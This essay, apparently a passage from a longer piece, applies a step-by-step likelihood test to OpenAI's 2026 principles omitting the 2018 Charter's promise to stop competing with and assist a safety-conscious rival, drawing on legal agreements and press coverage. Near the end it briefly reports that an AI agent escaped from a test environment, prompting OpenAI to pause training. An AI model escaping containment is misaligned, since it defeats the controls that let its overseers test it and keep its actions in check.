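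A duty to list every change would make omissions more informative, because companies now often leave out even changes they have little reason to hide. Suppose the duty made innocent companies more careful, so that they left out only 10% of weakenings, while a company trying to hide a weakening would risk a fine and leave it out half the time. The likelihood ratio for a missing entry would be 5, and a prior probability of 0.2 that the company was hiding something would rise to about 0.56. A missing entry would then be better evidence of hiding than any current changelog provides, but it would not show why the company weakened its principles.

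The more serious drawback is that companies might promise less. A company never has to list the removal of a commitment it didn't make, and lawyers like the Raines' could use each listed weakening as evidence. Suppose a promise earns goodwill worth 3, and publicly listing its withdrawal would do harm worth 5. A company that sees a 20% chance of withdrawing the promise expects to lose 1 and still makes it, while one that sees an 80% chance expects to lose 4 and leaves it out.

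This would partly be an improvement, because the remaining promises would come from companies that expected to keep them. But a promise can do some good even if the company later withdraws it. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards under a policy whose central commitment it dropped the following year. If a duty had discouraged Anthropic from making that commitment in 2023, the public might not have had those safeguards.

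Lawmakers can limit the retreat from firm promises by specifying subjects that every framework must cover, as SB 53 does, but a company can still cover them in vague language. They could also fine companies for leaving a change off the list but not for the change itself. With regulators, companies would then be better off disclosing a weakened commitment than hiding it. Private plaintiffs could still quote the list, so cautious lawyers would have some reason to advise against firm promises.

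## A step-by-step test, applied to OpenAI's 2026 principles

The new legal duties to explain a revision cover safety frameworks but not a company's general principles, so readers of principles have to work out for themselves what an omission means. They can do it in nine steps:

1. State the suspected intent in one sentence, and specify whether it is a knowing choice, a motive or a plan.
2. Fix the documents and their dates, and read the originals.
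3. Give a reason, independent of the suspicion, why the company should have mentioned the matter.
4. Classify the omission as an absence, a removal, a weakening or a relocation.
5. Search the company's other documents, including its agreements with governments, and correct the classification if necessary.
6. Check whether other companies mention the matter.
7. List the rival explanations and what each one predicts.
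8. Estimate the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the omission is if the suspicion is true), using the lowest and highest figures that a reasonable person could defend.
9. Name a later event that would confirm or refute the suspicion, and set a deadline.

Readers should write down their answers to steps 1 and 3 before they look at the company's later conduct.

OpenAI's principles of April 26, 2026 make a good test case because they do not repeat a promise from the company's 2018 Charter to step aside for a rival under certain conditions.

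### The promise and the suspicion

In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Critics call this the stop-and-assist commitment.

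The suspicion to test is that OpenAI has decided to keep competing even if another project meets these conditions. This is a claim about a plan, which goes further than a claim about a knowing choice.

The Charter dates from April 2018. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) found that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has a separate copy containing the same clause, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's website. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out the five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

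There are good reasons to expect the promise in the new text. Both documents are about the principles that guide OpenAI, and Altman discusses how the company will deal with "other AGI efforts". The new text, at about 1,000 words, is also more than twice as long as the Charter. But a company has less need to repeat a promise it still publishes elsewhere.

The same comparison for the whole Charter gives this result:

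| Commitment in the 2018 Charter | Counterpart in the 2026 principles |
|---|---|
| Use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid concentrating power | Yes, under democratisation |
| Treat humanity as its primary fiduciary duty | None |
| Minimise conflicts of interest | None |
| Do the research needed to make AGI safe | Yes, in a sentence on technical alignment |
| Get the rest of the field to adopt that research | None |
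| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and assist it | None, but OpenAI expects to work with other AGI efforts at times |
| Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | None |
| Cooperate with other institutions | Yes, under resilience |
| Share safety, policy and standards research | None |

Five of the other eight commitments also have no clear counterpart in the new principles, though another reader might find one for some of them. One of the five is the commitment to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which OpenAI has obviously not given up. So a Charter commitment's absence from the new principles is not a reliable sign that OpenAI has abandoned it.

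### Whether the Charter still applies

The omission is a removal if the new principles replaced the Charter, but only an absence from the newer document if both are in force.

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website on August 16, 2026, with the clause intact. The page describes it in the present tense as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Altman doesn't mention the Charter in his text or say that the 2026 principles replace it.

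Some of OpenAI's other pages could give a different impression. Its June 3 policy agenda describes OpenAI's work as "guided by five core principles", and *Our approach to public policy* adds that these principles "guide how we build AI". Neither page mentions the Charter, so someone who read only these would probably conclude that the five principles are the ones that govern OpenAI's work.

The best evidence of which text governs is an agreement from October 2025. OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, or PBC, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded concessions in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The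 agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists a similar condition.

OpenAI could not have cancelled that promise with a blog post. The promise still stands in the old document, so leaving it out of the new one did not withdraw it.

However, the promise is weak. The agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the October 2025 text or whatever OpenAI later posts there. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the mission set out in the corporation's "Delaware charter", but that is the corporation's certificate of incorporation. No such requirement covers the OpenAI Charter, which is a separate document.

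*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the renewed stop-and-assist commitment. But it pointed out that the commitment isn't in the certificate of incorporation and would legally bind the corporation only if it were.

The Charter used to have more force. An earlier letter from Not For Private Gain quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's previous for-profit company, under which the mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". Since the restructuring, the corporation's directors have been required to disregard shareholders' interests only on questions of safety and security. Giving up a race might count as such a question, but the agreement with California doesn't settle it. The restructuring, six months before the new principles, is probably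 the first place to look for when the promise lost force.

The agreement also makes it likely that people at OpenAI had the Charter in mind. One of the company's deputy general counsels signed the agreement, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But this doesn't show that Altman compared the new principles with the Charter before publishing them.

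Comparing OpenAI with its peers adds little, because none of its main rivals seems to have promised to help a competitor build AGI first. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's promise to delay its own models in two situations, which doesn't oblige it to assist anyone. OpenAI was unusual in making its promise in 2018, and leaving it out of the 2026 document doesn't set the company apart.

Relations between the companies may matter more, because OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was "value-aligned". Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious", while Altman had accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". OpenAI could easily decide that no rival qualified and keep competing without technically breaking its promise.

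### Four explanations and what they predict

The first explanation is that OpenAI has abandoned the promise. It would then leave the promise out of new statements, as it did in April, and might eventually delete it from the Charter, which it had not done by August. But deleting the clause would attract attention and could cause trouble with two attorneys general, so OpenAI would have a good reason to keep it even if it had abandoned the promise. The clause's presence in the Charter is therefore only mild evidence against this explanation.

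Another plausible explanation is that Altman was writing a document with a different purpose. Lack of space can't be the reason for the omission, because the new text is longer. Much of it covers matters people were already arguing over, such as data centres, access to AI and the power of a few companies. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a shift from AGI to these present-day questions and didn't mention the clause. The Decoder wrote that the principles were probably also an indirect reply to criticism of OpenAI's Pentagon deal. If the purpose was different, promises unrelated to rivals should be missing too, and several of them are missing.

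The third explanation is legal caution. The principles came out the day before the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI began. According to PBS, OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised the company would remain a nonprofit forever. Lawyers defending a company against claims about its old promises might well prefer that its chief executive not repeat another one.

But a cautious lawyer would also have wanted few new promises, and Altman made at least one, to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change. Leaving the clause out would also have achieved little, since anyone could still read it in the Charter. And if caution were the reason, OpenAI should have been readier to restate the promise once the danger had passed. In May, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's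 Altman over Elon Musk* reports, but the June policy agenda repeated the five principles without the clause. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a policy agenda is an odd place for such a promise and OpenAI still faced other lawsuits.

Finally, OpenAI may think that a crowded field has made the clause obsolete. In 2018 it was easier to imagine one careful project pulling ahead. If several companies are about equally close to AGI, it isn't clear which should stop and which they should assist.

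AGI had also become an awkward trigger for any commitment. Willison traces a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. At one stage, the companies reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, they assigned an expert panel to verify any claim to have reached AGI. On April 27, 2026, the day after Altman's principles appeared, they announced new terms that seem to have ended the clause.

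If OpenAI thought the promise to a single rival was obsolete, it would probably look for an arrangement among several developers instead. Altman's principles contain something like that. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is much weaker than the Charter's promise, because Altman doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation and OpenAI doesn't commit to helping anyone. Still, it counts against the idea that OpenAI had decided to race ahead whatever happened.

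OpenAI's conduct that autumn also fits this explanation. On September 9, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported the company's appeal for a slowdown. Three days later, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Altman wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside. Altman then went to the United Nations and called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

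On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

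None of this keeps the Charter's promise. Shared limits slow every company down and let OpenAI keep its place, which the Charter would require it to give up. The tone on competition has also changed. The Charter treated it as a danger, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company that prefers shared limits may be sincere about safety and still have no intention of stepping aside alone, so it can be hard to tell whether the promise became obsolete or OpenAI abandoned it.

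### Low and high estimates

If OpenAI had decided to keep competing regardless, the probability that it would leave the promise out of the new principles is high on any view. It is not quite 1, because a company can repeat a promise for show.

Reasonable people could disagree widely about how likely OpenAI would be to leave the promise out if it had made no such decision. A sympathetic reader might say 0.9, because the Charter was still online and Altman was writing about other things. A critic might say 0.3, because a company that took such an unusual promise seriously, and had recently reaffirmed the Charter to two attorneys general, would have included the promise even in 1,000 words.

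The Charter's other commitments suggest a figure in between, 0.625, because Altman left out five of the eight. This estimate treats all five omissions as innocent, which may be too generous to OpenAI, since a critic could be just as suspicious about the missing duty to humanity.

The reader also needs a prior probability that OpenAI had decided to keep competing. Someone who trusts the company might start at 0.3, and someone who doubts that any business would give up such a prize might start at 0.8. The last three columns give the probability after taking the omission into account:

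| Estimate | Omission if OpenAI had decided to keep competing | Omission if it had not | Likelihood ratio | Prior 0.3 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.625 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| High | 0.98 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The answers run from 0.31 to 0.93, and the prior accounts for most of the range. With the middle estimate, changing the prior from 0.3 to 0.8 moves the answer from 0.39 to 0.86. With a prior of 0.5, changing from the low estimate to the high one moves the answer only from 0.51 to 0.77.

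Later conduct can also shift the estimate. If a company prepared to keep the promise is twice as likely to pause at a competitive cost as one that has decided to keep racing, the September pause would lower the middle figure from 0.60 to 0.43. But OpenAI paused because of a failure in its own testing, not to help a rival, and the claim that the pause carried a competitive cost comes from OpenAI itself. Another reader could reasonably leave the figure at 0.60.

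### The strongest sentence, and what the press wrote

The evidence supports a sentence like this: "OpenAI's 2026 principles do not repeat its 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project close to AGI, but the promise was still on its website in August, and the company does not appear to have said whether it would keep that promise." A writer could add that somebody at OpenAI probably noticed the omission, and that the omission is slight evidence that the company would not step aside.

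Some press reports went further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, written for Euronews, Desmarais (2026) covered the clause under a heading stating that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". In the more careful text below it, Desmarais writes that the 2026 document does not mention stepping aside, and elsewhere quotes the passage about solving safety problems before proceeding. But Desmarais treats the new principles as an update of the old ones and does not mention that the Charter was still online.

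A comparison on index.vn (2026), apparently reposted from Business Insider, calls the change a "180-degree shift" on competition and claims that OpenAI implicitly put being competitive ahead of AI for everyone. It cites Altman's remark that OpenAI might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In Altman's principles, however, resilience means protecting society against dangers such as new pathogens and cyberattacks. Altman was describing a time when OpenAI might restrict its users for safety, so his remark doesn't support the claim that OpenAI put competition first.

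The same article's word counts are more reliable. It reports that "AGI" appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in the new principles, and both figures are correct. The article does not quote the passage about working with other AGI efforts, which contains one of the two uses in the new principles.

Digital Today, a South Korean news site, cites Business Insider and describes a "sweeping overhaul" of OpenAI's core operating principles. Journalists writing that week could not have known what OpenAI would do in the autumn, but its agreement with California was already six months old.

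### What would settle the question

The most direct test would come if a rival met the Charter's conditions. Even then, the result might never be clear, because OpenAI would help judge whether the rival was close enough to AGI and sufficiently value-aligned.

OpenAI's share prospectus would be a better test. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A prospectus has to tell investors about important risks, and a promise to stop competing just when AGI was close would surely be one. A warning that OpenAI might have to honour the clause would be strong evidence against the suspicion, while a statement that the clause did not oblige it to stop would come close to confirming it.

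Even an omission would be more informative in a prospectus than in the April principles. A company might leave the promise out of a prospectus with probability 0.2 if it felt bound by it, and 0.9 if it had decided to ignore it. The likelihood ratio would be 4.5, enough to raise the probability that the company had decided to ignore the promise from 0.5 to about 0.82.

OpenAI could also answer the question without selling any shares. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked it to publish any information about how it would put the clause into practice. OpenAI could do so in the public report on progress towards the mission that its agreement with California requires at least once a year. A deletion from the Charter, or a request to California to drop the Charter from the agreement, would be good evidence for the suspicion. A reader could set the end of 2027 as the deadline. If none of these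 things has happened by then, the test is inconclusive and should not count as confirmation.
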